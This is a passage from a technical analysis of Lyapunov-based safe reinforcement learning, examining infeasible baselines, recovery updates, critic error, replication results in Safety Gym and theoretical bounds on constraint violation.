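| Imitation of the data | 4.36 | 19.04 | 12.14 | 5.38 |
| BCQ-Lag (policy near the data, weighted cost) | 8.40 | 63.94 | 14.92 | 0.07 |
| CPQ (pessimistic cost critic) | 0.00 | 14.7 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
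| COptiDICE (learns an occupancy) | 11.41 | 0.00 | 7.84 | 2.34 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Only their method met the cost limit on all four running tasks. Pessimism alone and staying near the data with a weighted cost both failed badly on HalfCheetah. Further experiments vary the cost limit and the penalty strength, but not the number of critics or the margin, so they do not show how much the ensemble contributed.

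## What happens when the baseline policy already breaks the limit?

Consistent feasibility guarantees that each update of a feasible policy is also feasible, so it requires a feasible baseline. A learning agent's baseline may be infeasible because the agent started from an untrained policy or because critic errors let an earlier update exceed the limit. The consequences depend on whether the cost critic's estimate also exceeds the limit.

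### A negative auxiliary cost

Suppose the baseline's true cost is above d0 and the agent's estimate of it is correct. The auxiliary cost ε̃ is then negative, and the Lyapunov constraint requires the new policy's expected cost to be at least |ε̃| lower than the baseline's at every state. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 and a baseline cost of 12, the required reduction is 0.02 per state. Over a run these reductions add up to 2, the amount by which the baseline exceeds the limit, so a policy that satisfied the constraint everywhere would be feasible.

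When the baseline policy breaks the limit, the constraint set is often empty, even if the CMDP has many feasible policies. The constraints require a policy to reduce cost in every state, which is impossible if the baseline already takes the lowest-cost action in even one of them. For example, a robot that has passed its last obstacle has no remaining cost to reduce.

Choosing the auxiliary cost with the largest sum does not help either, because the allowance is negative and a cost that is non-negative at every state cannot have a negative sum.

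In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 1, a baseline that plays fast with probability 1/4 has a true cost of 1.84, so ε̃ = 0.1 · (1 − 1.84) = −0.084. The agent has only one action at h, so the left side of the constraint there is 0, which is greater than ε̃. Therefore no policy satisfies the constraint, even though always playing safe would have a cost of 0.

The agent could enforce the constraint only at s, where it has a choice. There, Q_D is 2.39 for fast and 1.65 for safe, a difference of 0.735. The constraint (p − 0.25) · 0.735 ≤ −0.084 allows p up to 0.136, which gives a true cost of 1.09. The remaining excess of 0.09 is the cost reduction the agent could not make at h, which is 0.084 for each of 1.09 discounted visits.

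Repeating this update lowers the cost to 1.009 and then 1.0009. Each round removes about nine tenths of the remaining excess over the limit of 1, so the cost never quite reaches the limit. If the agent aims for 0.95 instead of 1, the cost reaches 0.96 after two rounds, which is feasible.

The difficulty comes from requiring the same saving in every state. An auxiliary cost of −0.1025 at s and 0 at h would bring the agent exactly to the limit in one round, because the baseline makes 8.16 discounted visits to s and 8.16 · 0.1025 = 0.84. But in a large problem, the agent would need the cost critic to learn where savings are possible.

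### What the deep algorithms would do

Chow and colleagues do not specify in their pseudo-code what the agent should do when the constraint has no solution. The formulas imply different behaviour in each algorithm.

For safe DQN and safe DPI, they suggest replacing the linear program with a smoother version. It gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( −(Q(x,a) + λ·Q_L(x,a)) / τ ),

where Q is the task critic's estimate, τ sets the amount of randomness, and the agent searches for a weight λ that satisfies the constraint. If no policy can satisfy it, the search keeps raising λ, and the agent almost always picks the action with the lowest Q_L. With a constant ε̃ in the discounted setting, that is the action with the lowest estimated constraint cost, a sensible fallback.

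In the 2018 setting, a negative ε̃ also favors longer runs, because Q_L = Q̂ + ε̃·Q̂_T falls as the expected number of steps rises. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 7 and runs of 40 steps, ε̃ is −0.05. An action that adds 0.5 to the constraint cost and 20 steps to the run changes Q_L by 0.5 − 0.05 · 20 = −0.5, so it satisfies the constraint at that state. The agent would then have to reduce the constraint cost further during the extra steps, which may be impossible.

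Action projection always finds a solution if the critic's slope is not 0, but the solution may be absurd. In the speed example, with a baseline speed of 1.0 and a slope of 0.5, an ε̃ of −0.02 lowers the maximum speed to 0.96. With a slope of 0.01, the layer has to lower the speed by 2, to −1.0, for the same predicted reduction in cost. Slopes are small near the lowest-cost action, which is also where the exact constraint is most likely to have no solution.

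Parameter projection requires the cost reduction only on average. In the two-state example, averaging over the baseline's discounted visits gives p = 0.11 and a true cost of 0.90, so the policy becomes feasible in one round. Averaging helps here because a larger reduction at s makes up for the lack of one at h.

### Setting negative values to zero

Clipping the auxiliary cost to max(0, ε̃) is a simple way to avoid an empty constraint set, because the baseline then always satisfies its own constraint. If the values are exact, the argument of the safety proof then shows that the new policy's cost is no higher than the baseline's from any state (D_π ≤ D_πB).

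But the updated policy may still break the limit. In the two-state example, the clipped constraint is (p − 0.25) · 0.735 ≤ 0, so p can be at most 0.25. Since the task favours fast, the agent keeps p at 0.25, and its cost stays at 1.84 in every later round. The table compares the updates with exact values.

| Update from a baseline with p = 0.25 | New p | New true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint at every state | none exists | – |
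| Constraint at s only | 0.136 | 1.09 |
| Constraint averaged over the baseline's visits | 0.110 | 0.90 |
| Clipped constraint | 0.25 | 1.84 |

With a learned critic, clipping also removes the protection against accumulating errors. The performance-difference lemma now gives

D_π(x0) ≤ D_πB(x0) + E( Σ_t γ^t · Σ_a (π_B(a|x_t) − π(a|x_t)) · e(x_t,a) ), following π.

This bound starts from the baseline's cost, not from the limit d0. If the critic error is at most 0.1, the policy changes at most a tenth of its decisions, and γ is 0.99, each round can add up to 2 to the cost, so ten rounds can add up to 20.

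Suppose a robot has several speed levels, and in every state, using the next level up for one step raises the expected cumulative cost by 0.05. The limit is 10 and the baseline's cost is 12. The critic is exact except that it underestimates the cost of the next level by 0.05, so that level appears to add no cost. The clipped constraint therefore allows the robot to switch to it in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the true cost by 0.05/(1−0.99) = 5, to 17. If each retrained critic has the same error for the next level up, the cost rises to 22, then 27.

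The critic estimates the baseline's cost correctly in every round, so its estimates show that the agent's cost is rising, but clipping discards this information. Without clipping, the constraint would have required an estimated cost reduction of 0.02 in the first round, which would have ruled out the faster level.

### A violation the critic does not show

If the critic's estimate at x0 is below the limit while the true cost is above it, the agent gets an allowance for extra cost even though the baseline already exceeds the limit. Suppose the critic in the two-state example underestimates every cost by 1. It then estimates the baseline's cost as 0.84 instead of 1.84, so ε̃ is 0.016 instead of −0.084. The estimated cost differences between actions are still correct, but the constraint allows p to rise to 0.272, which raises the true cost to 1.97.

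If the critic's error stays constant, further rounds bring the cost closer to the residual bound of 2 but not beyond it. Over many rounds, this error can therefore do less damage than clipping with an accurate estimate of the baseline's cost.

When the baseline policy already breaks the limit, correcting the critic reveals the violation but does not fix it, and can leave the constraint set empty. Averaging costs over complete episodes tests the baseline without relying on the critic, though a reliable result may take many episodes.

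### Where the first baseline comes from

In the planning experiments, where the agent knew the transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost.

An agent without a model must first learn a policy that minimizes cost, and it may break the limit while doing so. If it uses Q-learning for this, the critic will also tend to underestimate the cost. Training in a simulator would avoid real damage, but the resulting policy might break the limit in the real environment. The lowest-cost policy may also be too passive to provide useful data. For example, a robot that avoids collisions by standing still gives its critic little information about the cost of moving.

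Chow and colleagues started their 2018 learning experiments from a randomised baseline to make the tasks harder, although their pseudo-code takes a feasible policy as input. They report that once the agent found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. The experiments therefore tested whether the agent could both reach and maintain feasibility, while the proof covers only maintaining it.

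Early in such a run, the learned auxiliary cost can be badly wrong. If a random policy spread 100 steps evenly over a grid with obstacles on 30% of its squares, its cost would be 30. With a limit of 5, the correct auxiliary cost, ε̃, would be (5 − 30)/100 = −0.25. But if the untrained networks estimated 0.5 for the cost and 1 for the number of steps, ε̃ would be (5 − 0.5)/1 = 4.5, and the constraint would exclude almost nothing.

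### The safeguard update

The safeguard update that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2019 ignores the task and reduces only the constraint cost:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α_sg · ∇_θ D_πθ(x0), evaluated at θ_k.

The agent switches to the safeguard update as soon as its policy violates a constraint. If there are several constraints, the update targets the one with the worst violation. Setting the update's learning rate, α_sg, much higher than the normal rate speeds up recovery but can make the policy too conservative.

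In the two-state example, let p itself be the policy's parameter. At p = 0.25, the gradient is 6.0. With α_sg = 0.005, the agent meets the cost limit after four updates, with p = 0.121 and a cost of 0.98. With α_sg = 0.05, the first update would take p below 0, so the agent stops playing fast.

The safeguard update avoids the empty constraint set because it does not require a particular cost reduction at each state, but it still needs an estimate of the gradient. With exact values, this gradient is the discounted number of visits to s times the cost difference between the actions, 8.16 · 0.735 = 6.0. If the critic underestimates the cost of fast by 0.4, the gradient falls by more than half and recovery is slower. If it underestimates that cost by 0.8, the gradient changes sign and the update raises the true cost.

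The error that caused the violation may also prevent the agent from recovering. New data help, because an agent that chooses the fast action too often also collects many samples of what follows. The agent can also estimate the gradient without a critic, from the total costs of complete runs. Chow and colleagues describe such an estimate for the Lagrangian method but warn that its variance can be high, especially for long runs.

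Even with an exact gradient, the agent can recover most slowly where its violation is large, because the gradient there can be very small. Suppose the policy computes p as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as a network with two actions commonly does. At θ = 5, p is 0.993 and the cost is 4.72, but the cost's gradient with respect to θ is only 0.017, compared with 1.12 at p = 0.25.

Finally, the agent has to detect the violation. If it compares V̂(x0) with d0, an underestimate at the start state keeps the safeguard off. A noisy estimate can also trigger it unnecessarily and reduce task performance. Chow and colleagues treated the safeguard as an option in their hyperparameter search and reported the best setting for each algorithm, so their results do not isolate its effect.

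### What recent work proves about recovery

CPO has a similar recovery step. Each update must stay within a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If no policy in that region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO ignores reward and only reduces the cost.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) proposes requiring each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, so that the update always has a solution. This could also repair the Lyapunov constraint. With a fraction of one half at each state, the agent in the two-state example would not need to reduce cost at h and would halve p at s. Its cost would fall from 1.84 to 1.01 in the first round and to 0.53 in the second.

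A trust region can also prevent a policy from ever fully recovering. An example in *SB-TRPO* relies on the KL limit keeping every action probability strictly between 0 and 1 if it starts there. If the cost limit in the two-state example were 0, only p = 0 would be feasible, and no finite number of such updates could reach it.

*CSPO* (2026) estimates how far the policy's parameters are from the feasible set. To first order, the distance is the excess cost divided by the length of its gradient. In the two-state example, this gives 0.84/6.0 = 0.14, which is more than the true distance of 0.127, so a step of that size would make the policy feasible. If the critic overestimated the gradient by 50%, the step would be only 0.093 and the policy would stay infeasible.

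*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's recovery step to value at risk, the cost level that a run exceeds with only a chosen small probability. The agent first reduces the mean cost until it meets its condition. It then does the same for a bound based on the mean and standard deviation of the cost, before returning to the task. According to the paper, none of these updates guarantees that the policy will meet the value-at-risk constraint.

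Some proofs show that recovery steps reduce the violation but don't bound how many steps recovery takes. A lemma in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) shows that a small enough recovery step reduces the squared estimated violation unless the gradient of that squared violation is 0, which can happen at a local optimum that is still infeasible. The paper concludes that the agent approaches the feasible set asymptotically, but a decrease at every step does not ensure this. For example, the violation could fall from 2 to 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on without ever dropping below 1.

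*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) proves convergence to the feasible set "either asymptotically or in finite time" if the optimisation problem behind each update remains solvable. In the Lyapunov method, an infeasible baseline can make that problem unsolvable.

*TRIDENT* (2026), which uses a linearised Lyapunov constraint for several agents, states in its proof that recovery reduces the violation by at least a fixed fraction per update and that the total violation over K updates grows no faster than √K. If recovery halved the excess each time, eight updates would reduce it from 2 to below 0.01. Gradient descent achieves such a geometric rate only if the squared gradient remains at least proportional to the excess. In the example with θ = 5, the excess is 3.72 but the squared gradient is only 0.0003. The √K bound also doesn't limit how long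 any one violation lasts.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) studies robust CMDPs, where the limits must hold in the worst of several possible environments. It bounds the number of iterations needed to find a policy that exceeds each limit by at most ε and has a task cost within ε of the optimum. The bound grows with ε^(−4) and (1−γ)^(−4), among other factors. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, these two factors alone multiply to 10^12. The theorem covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so it does not bound how far earlier policies exceed the limits.

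## How well did the trained policies keep to the limit in experiments?

The policies that Chow and colleagues trained mostly stayed within the limit in the group's own simulated tasks, but not in robot navigation. When other researchers re-implemented the method in 2021, about half of its policies broke the limit on eight navigation tasks. These tests all date from 2018 to 2021, and there seem to be no replications from 2025 or 2026, so the results apply to older networks and implementations.

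### The grid world with learned critics

In 2018, Chow and colleagues trained safe DQN and safe DPI on the 25-by-25 grid from their planning experiments. The agent lost 1 for each move and gained 1,000 for reaching the goal, and 5% of its moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Unlike in the planning runs, the agent learned its critics from experience, starting from a randomised policy.

The learning runs used limits of 1 and 5. The agent observed either an image of the whole map or a one-hot code, a list of 625 numbers with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell. The one-hot code does not show which cells are neighbours, so the critic has little basis for estimating the cost of a cell the agent has never visited.

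Both algorithms solved the task with either limit and either observation, and their returns were sometimes close to those of the unconstrained versions. The Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to break the limit during training, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good weight. With the one-hot code and a limit of 5, it did not stay within the limit throughout training.

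Chow and colleagues observed that policies stayed safe once the agent had found a safe one. They based this on curves that average over 20 trials, and an average can hide a single unsafe trial. If 19 trials have a cost of 4 and one has a cost of 20, the average is 4.8, below the limit of 5.

A safe policy also does not imply an accurate critic, because unused allowance can offset the residuals. If the residuals add up to 1 and the policy leaves 1.5 of the allowance unused, its cost is still 0.5 below the limit. This ambiguity does not arise in the planning runs, because they had no critic error.

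### Four simulated control tasks

In 2019, Chow and colleagues tested the continuous-action algorithms on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten random seeds for each.

| Task | Constraint cost | Steps per episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 1 per step more than 2.5 from the centre line | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 1 per bomb collected | 15 | 4 for DDPG, 2 for PPO |
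| Ant-Gather | 1 per bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 for DDPG, 5 for PPO |

The limits are fairly permissive. In HalfCheetah-Safe, the robot may break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. Ant-Gather has only eight bombs, so if the agent can collect each bomb just once, no policy can exceed the DDPG limit of 10.

The Lyapunov algorithms quickly brought the average cost below the limit and kept it there. The unconstrained algorithms exceeded the limit, and with the Lagrangian method the cost fluctuated around it. In Point-Circle, the Lagrangian version of DDPG earned much more reward than the Lyapunov versions but exceeded the limit more often, while the Lagrangian and Lyapunov versions of PPO performed about equally well.

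In many cases, action projection learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. Chow and colleagues attribute this to less conservative updates and smoother gradients. It may also help that action projection doesn't average over states.

The DDPG versions usually learned faster, but the PPO versions controlled the cost more tightly and could meet lower limits. Chow and colleagues attribute DDPG's looser control to off-policy data. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because PPO also penalises large policy changes, which reduces the effect of critic errors even when all the data come from the current policy. Training SDDPG with and without data from earlier policies, with everything else unchanged, could separate the two effects.

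The experiments also do not show whether the Lyapunov algorithms control costs better than CPO as published, because Chow and colleagues used their own SPPO in its place.

The reported results for every algorithm come from the setting with the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction, found by searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. An engineer who wants to avoid violations during training cannot choose settings this way on a real robot, because the search runs many unsafe policies.

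The shaded bands around the curves cover one standard deviation over the ten seeds. If costs are normally distributed across seeds and the top of the band just touches the limit, about one seed in six exceeds the limit.

### Robot navigation

In the harder navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without a map. It received the goal's relative position and laser-scanner measurements of the distance to obstacles in 64 directions. The constraint cost depended on the robot's speed while it was touching an obstacle, so the limit allowed gentle contact but not hard collisions.

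Across 50 runs, every method settled above the limit of 100, including the Lyapunov algorithms. Chow and colleagues attribute this to function approximation error and the randomness of the task, but they also call the limit overly conservative. If no policy the network can represent has a cost below 100, even an exact critic would not make the agent safe. Training an agent to minimise only the constraint cost would have helped to check whether such a policy exists.

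The robot's limited view is another possible source of error. Two places can produce the same laser readings but have different obstacles further ahead. The critic has to give both the same estimate, however much data the agent collects.

The size of the violation is hard to interpret. The printed formula divides the speed at each step by the 100 steps of an episode, so the total is an average speed during contact. The robot's top speed is 7 km/h, so this total could not come near 100 in ordinary units of speed, and the published curves must use another scale.

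The Lyapunov agents still had higher success rates than the others. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before its collision cost reached the limit. Many runs can succeed even when the average cost is above the limit. For example, if 80 runs have a cost of 20 and 20 runs have a cost of 500, the average is 116.

Chow and colleagues also tested the trained policies in a larger simulated building, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for all methods, but the Lyapunov policies succeeded more often than the others and had lower constraint costs.

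Finally, they ran an action-projection policy on a real 150-kilogram robot in an office, where it repeated 12 tasks five times. They report that it robustly avoided walls, furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. But 60 trips are too few to establish a low collision rate, because even if the robot had no collisions, the true rate could be as high as about 5% per trip at the 95% confidence level.

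### A later test in Safety Gym

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* gives the most informative independent figures. It compares several algorithms on 12 Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, using three seeds and 20 million training steps per task. Every safe algorithm started from the same policy, which had learned only to minimise the constraint cost. The original code for the Lyapunov method was unavailable, so the comparison uses a new implementation of SDDPG with action projection.

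The paper also introduces its own algorithm, LBPO, which keeps the Lyapunov constraint but replaces the projection with a barrier. The barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as the estimated cost increase Δ approaches the auxiliary cost:

penalty = −β · log(ε̃ − Δ).

LBPO uses the slope of this penalty at the baseline, where Δ = 0. That slope is β/ε̃, so the barrier acts as a weight on the cost critic that rises as the baseline approaches the limit. With β = 0.005, the weight is 0.25 when ε̃ is 0.02 and 5 when ε̃ is 0.001. If the baseline exceeds the limit, ε̃ is negative and the penalty is undefined.

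LBPO also estimates the baseline's cost from complete runs of the current policy, so the allowance does not grow if the critic underestimates the cost at the start state.

The table shows the percentage of policies that broke the limit during training on the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. "Recovery only" is a control algorithm that ignores the constraint while its latest policy is safe and otherwise only reduces the cost.

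| Task | Lyapunov (SDDPG) | CPO | PPO with Lagrangian | Recovery only | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 78 | 79 | 48 | 85 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | 98 | 75 | 60 | 94 | 34 |
| PointPush1 | 12 | 14 | 51 | 19 | 0 |
| PointPush2 | 36 | 66 | 51 | 77 | 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 54 | 89 | 56 | 79 | 3 |
| CarGoal2 | 68 | 57 | 61 | 84 | 0 |
| CarPush1 | 26 | 10 | 39 | 23 | 1 |
| CarPush2 | 23 | 49 | 58 | 79 | 3 |
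| Average | 49 | 55 | 53 | 68 | 6 |

On average, the Lyapunov method was hardly safer than the Lagrangian method, in clear contrast to Chow and colleagues' results. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, none of its policies broke the limit, but their final returns were at most 0.3% of unconstrained PPO's, so the robot barely moved towards its goals and had little opportunity to hit anything.

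PointGoal2 is a special case because even agents trained only to reduce the constraint cost did not become safe. The first baseline was already infeasible, so the safety proof did not apply.

In the other seven tasks, the Lyapunov method started from a safe policy but still produced many unsafe ones. In the grid-world comparison, safe DQN met the limit only late in training. Both results cast doubt on whether Chow and colleagues' observation that safe policies stay safe holds for other tasks and implementations.

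### How much of this is critic error?

The Safety Gym figures do not show that critic errors caused the violations. The re-implemented agent trained a policy network to imitate the corrected actions, and *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* names both errors in this imitation and the method's sensitivity to critic errors as causes of frequent violations.

Sampling noise could also inflate the percentages. LBPO collects 30 runs for each policy. If costs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 25, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of 4.6. A policy with a true cost of exactly 25 would appear unsafe about half the time, and one with a true cost of 20 about 14% of the time. An algorithm that uses its whole allowance would therefore look much worse than one that keeps a margin, as LBPO does, even if both met the limit. But this noise cannot explain the 78% in PointGoal1 or the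 98% in PointGoal2.

Discounting may also matter, because the training curves show the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step run against the limit of 25, while the paper's Lyapunov constraint uses the discounted cost. A cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 without discounting but only 2.5 with γ = 0.99. Unless the implementation converts the limit to its discounted equivalent, the agent would allow about ten times too much cost, even with a perfectly accurate critic.

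The percentages also don't measure how far the policies exceeded the limit. A policy with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 100, although the residual bound concerns the size of the excess.

### Preventing violations or recovering from them

The recovery-only control tests whether the constraint adds anything to the recovery step. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* concludes that recovery alone is enough to explain the performance of CPO and the Lyapunov method. Both methods took many recovery steps in their first 400 updates, often about as many as the control, and this supports the conclusion.

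This conclusion seems too strong for the Lyapunov method, which had fewer violations than the control in six of the eight tasks. Part of the difference may come from slower progress, since the control also had a higher return in six tasks. But in CarPush2, the two had almost the same return (37% and 40% of unconstrained PPO's), while 23% of the Lyapunov policies broke the limit compared with 79% of the control's. This suggests that the constraint prevented some violations, though the evidence is limited to three seeds.

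The same question applies to the 2019 results, because the search over settings included the safeguard. An agent that repeatedly exceeds the limit and recovers can still have an average cost below that limit.

### Varying the amount of data for the critic

One small experiment in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* comes closer to testing the effect of critic error. An agent starts at the origin of a plane and moves for ten steps. It can move up to 0.2 in each direction per step, and random noise also shifts it. Its reward and its constraint cost both equal its distance from the origin, with a limit of 2 on the cost, so it can increase its reward only by increasing its cost.

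This task leaves little room for error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, an agent that never moves has an undiscounted cost of about 2.4, which exceeds the limit, and an agent that always steers back to the origin has a cost of about 1.1.

The experiment varied the number of samples used to train the cost critic and counted violations over 100 rounds of training, with five seeds. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and the Lyapunov method but much less for LBPO. This is the most direct evidence that a poorly trained cost critic makes the Lyapunov method less safe.

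The experiment varies the amount of data but does not measure the resulting critic error. Fewer samples may make the critic noisier without biasing it, and they may affect the estimate of the baseline's cost as well as the comparison between actions. LBPO's advantage probably comes from its margin, because a critic error must be larger to push the policy over the limit.

### The missing measurement

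No published experiment with this method seems to report both the critic error and the constraint violation. In 2019, Chow and colleagues listed robustness to violations "in the presence of function approximation errors" among the things they wanted to assess, but reported only returns and constraint costs. In the 2020 version, they dropped that phrase and described the aim as robustness to constraint violation during training.

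Researchers would not need a model of the environment to make this measurement. After each update, they could freeze the critic, run the new policy and record the temporal-difference error at every step. Averaged over many runs, the discounted sum of these errors equals the discounted sum of the residuals. The critic must not have trained on these runs, because it can fit the random outcomes in its training data.

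The same runs also give the policy's true cost and the amount by which it violates the learned constraint or stays below it at each state. The excess over the limit can then be split exactly into critic error, errors in enforcing the constraint and unused allowance. This split would have shown how much of the excess came from the critic in the navigation task, and would have separated the critic's errors from those of the imitation step in Safety Gym.

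## Which bounds on the violation survive, and what do they require?

Measuring the new policy's cost on its own runs can reveal a violation only after it has happened. To prevent a violation, the agent needs an upper bound on that cost before it adopts the policy. The available guarantees cover different policies (the next one, the final one or an average over training), and some assume an exact critic. With realistic numbers, several of them give bounds above the highest cost the agent could incur.

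### Estimating the residual bound in advance

The residual bound derived earlier holds for any critic, but it depends on the average residual under the new policy's occupancy, divided by 1−γ. The agent cannot compute this average in advance because it does not know which states the new policy will visit. The largest residual over all states and actions would be a safe substitute, but a finite sample can miss it. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so one step gives the residual exactly, and the agent finds no residual above 0.01 in 1,000 random steps. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of such steps could still have a larger one. If costs are at most 1 per step and the critic's outputs lie between 0 and 100, a residual can be as large as 100. With γ = 0.99, these larger residuals could add 0.003 · 100 / 0.01 = 30 to the bound, even if the new policy's steps followed the same distribution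 as the sampled ones.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a closely related identity, in which a policy's true total cost equals the estimate at the start plus the expected discounted sum of temporal-difference errors along its runs. Once the agent has run the policy, it can therefore learn as much about the total cost by adding up the costs as by adding up these errors.

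### The bound for constrained policy optimization

CPO, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduce, avoids the unknown occupancy by averaging its constraint over the baseline's states. It also limits the average KL divergence between the two policies to δ. If the agent solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 + √(2δ) · γ · A / (1−γ)²,

where A is the largest expected change in cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step and the baseline afterwards.

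The extra term accounts for the error from using the wrong policy's state distribution. The absolute differences between the two policies' discounted state distributions sum to at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies. Each unit of difference can leave a cost of up to A/(1−γ) uncounted, and by Pinsker's inequality the average distance is at most √(δ/2). Multiplying these three factors gives the formula.

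With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A = 1, the bound allows an excess of up to 1,400. This is uninformative if each step costs at most 1, because no policy can then have a discounted total above 100. With a limit of 10, the bound is informative only if A is below 0.064. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.5 with A = 1, the agent would have to reduce δ to about 10⁻⁹.

A small policy change also makes A smaller, which lowers the bound somewhat. If the KL limit held at every state and the costs of any two actions differed by at most 0.5, A would be at most 0.035 and the bound on the excess would be 49.5, still five times the cost limit.

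Achiam and colleagues also describe an update with no violation, which subtracts a penalty for the policy change from the allowance. For a baseline cost of 8, a limit of 10 and A = 0.1, it permits an average KL divergence of about 0.000002, or a change in one decision out of 1,000. They consider such steps too small for practical use, so CPO instead sets a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence.

The bound does not grow over successive updates, because it starts from d0 each time. It also covers the parameter-projection version of the Lyapunov method, which imposes the same averaged constraint as CPO, if the critic is exact and the agent does not linearise the constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that its bounds and CPO's both leave out the error from estimating advantages and expected costs.

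Critic error raises the excess by the agent's underestimate of the baseline's cost, plus 1/(1−γ) times its average underestimate of the change in cost. That average covers the states the baseline visits and the actions the new policy takes in them. With γ = 0.99, an average underestimate of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the excess.

### A version that works with any critic

The theorem behind CPO's bound does not need exact values. For any critic V̂, it gives

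D_π(x0) ≤ D_πB(x0) + S/(1−γ) + 2·γ·M·TV/(1−γ)².

S is the average, over the baseline's steps, of (π(a|x)/π_B(a|x) − 1) · (d(x) + γ·V̂(x′) − V̂(x)). M is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average temporal-difference error. TV here is the total variation distance averaged over the baseline's states.

The agent can estimate everything in this formula except M before it runs the new policy. Complete runs of the baseline give D_πB(x0) and S, and the two policies' action probabilities give TV. M is again a maximum over all states. If M is 0.1, the last term is 19.8 for a TV of 0.01 and about 2 for a TV of 0.001, so this version also requires very small updates. The baseline must also take every action that the new policy might take. In the two-state example, the first baseline never plays fast, so the ratio in S is undefined for that action and the theorem gives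 no usable bound.

### CRPO includes the critic error but covers an average

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) accounts for a learned neural critic. In each iteration, the agent estimates the cost of its current policy by temporal-difference learning. If the estimate is at most d0 plus a tolerance, the agent adds the policy to a list and takes a step to improve the task objective. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce the cost. At the end, it picks a policy from the list at random.

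With high probability, the expected cost of this random pick exceeds d0 by at most an amount of the order of

1/((1−γ)·√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 · m^(1/8)),

where T is the number of iterations and m the width of the network. (The second term also has a logarithmic factor.) The argument behind it is simple. Every policy on the list had an estimated cost of at most d0 plus the tolerance, so its true cost can be higher only by the error of that estimate.

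The theorem bounds only an average over the listed policies, and it leaves out every policy that failed the test. The agent had already adopted the failed policies and collected data with them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety during training, which the Lyapunov method is meant to provide.

The second term shrinks very slowly as the network gets wider. For γ = 0.99, (1−γ)^−2.5 is 100,000, and a network with a million hidden units reduces this only to about 17,800. Ignoring the unstated constants, the term would fall to 1 at a width of 10⁴⁰. The tolerance, as printed, also contains the term m/((1−γ)·√T), so a network of that width would need about 10⁸⁴ iterations to bring this term down to 1.

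The assumptions are also restrictive. The network has two layers, and training changes only the first, whose weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. The true cost value functions have to belong to a class of infinitely wide networks of this type. The critic learns from fresh steps of the current policy, not from a replay buffer. The error bound applies to the critic's average error over the states that the policy visits in the long run, whereas the test uses estimates at the start of a run. The error could be large at a start state that the policy seldom revisits without much effect on that average.

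In practice the method did far better than the formula suggests. Xu and colleagues trained it on two simulated balancing and swinging tasks with two constraints each, and the costs averaged over ten seeds stayed close to the limits. These networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, a design the theorem does not cover.

### Zero violation on average

Some primal-dual methods, which refine the Lagrangian method, have a proof of "zero violation". In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023) prove this by aiming for a stricter limit, d0 − κ. They choose the margin κ large enough to cover the violation that the algorithm's oscillations and sampling errors can cause.

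The theorem states that the average cost over all training iterations is at most d0. If d0 is 10, an agent whose policies alternate between costs of 0 and 20 meets this bound, even though half of its policies are unsafe.

The margin shrinks as the number of iterations grows. For γ = 0.99 and 10,000 iterations, the printed formula gives a κ of at least 2.4. The proof also assumes that some policy is strictly feasible, that the Lagrangian weight stays bounded, and that the policy network can closely match any policy that depends only on the current state.

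The agent in this method estimates values by adding up the costs of sampled runs of its current policy, not with a temporal-difference critic. Each run ends after a random number of steps. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, so their errors tend to cancel over many iterations. A learned critic's bias would not cancel, so if the agent underestimated the cost by 0.5 in every iteration, κ would have to be 0.5 larger.

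Bai and colleagues tested the method on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With a margin (κ = 0.5) the violation disappeared, but without one some violation remained after 7,000 iterations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the guarantee closest to the one the Lyapunov method is meant to provide. With high probability, every policy the agent runs during training meets the limit on expected cost. The agent adds a confidence margin to each cost estimate and considers only policies whose estimate plus margin is within the limit.

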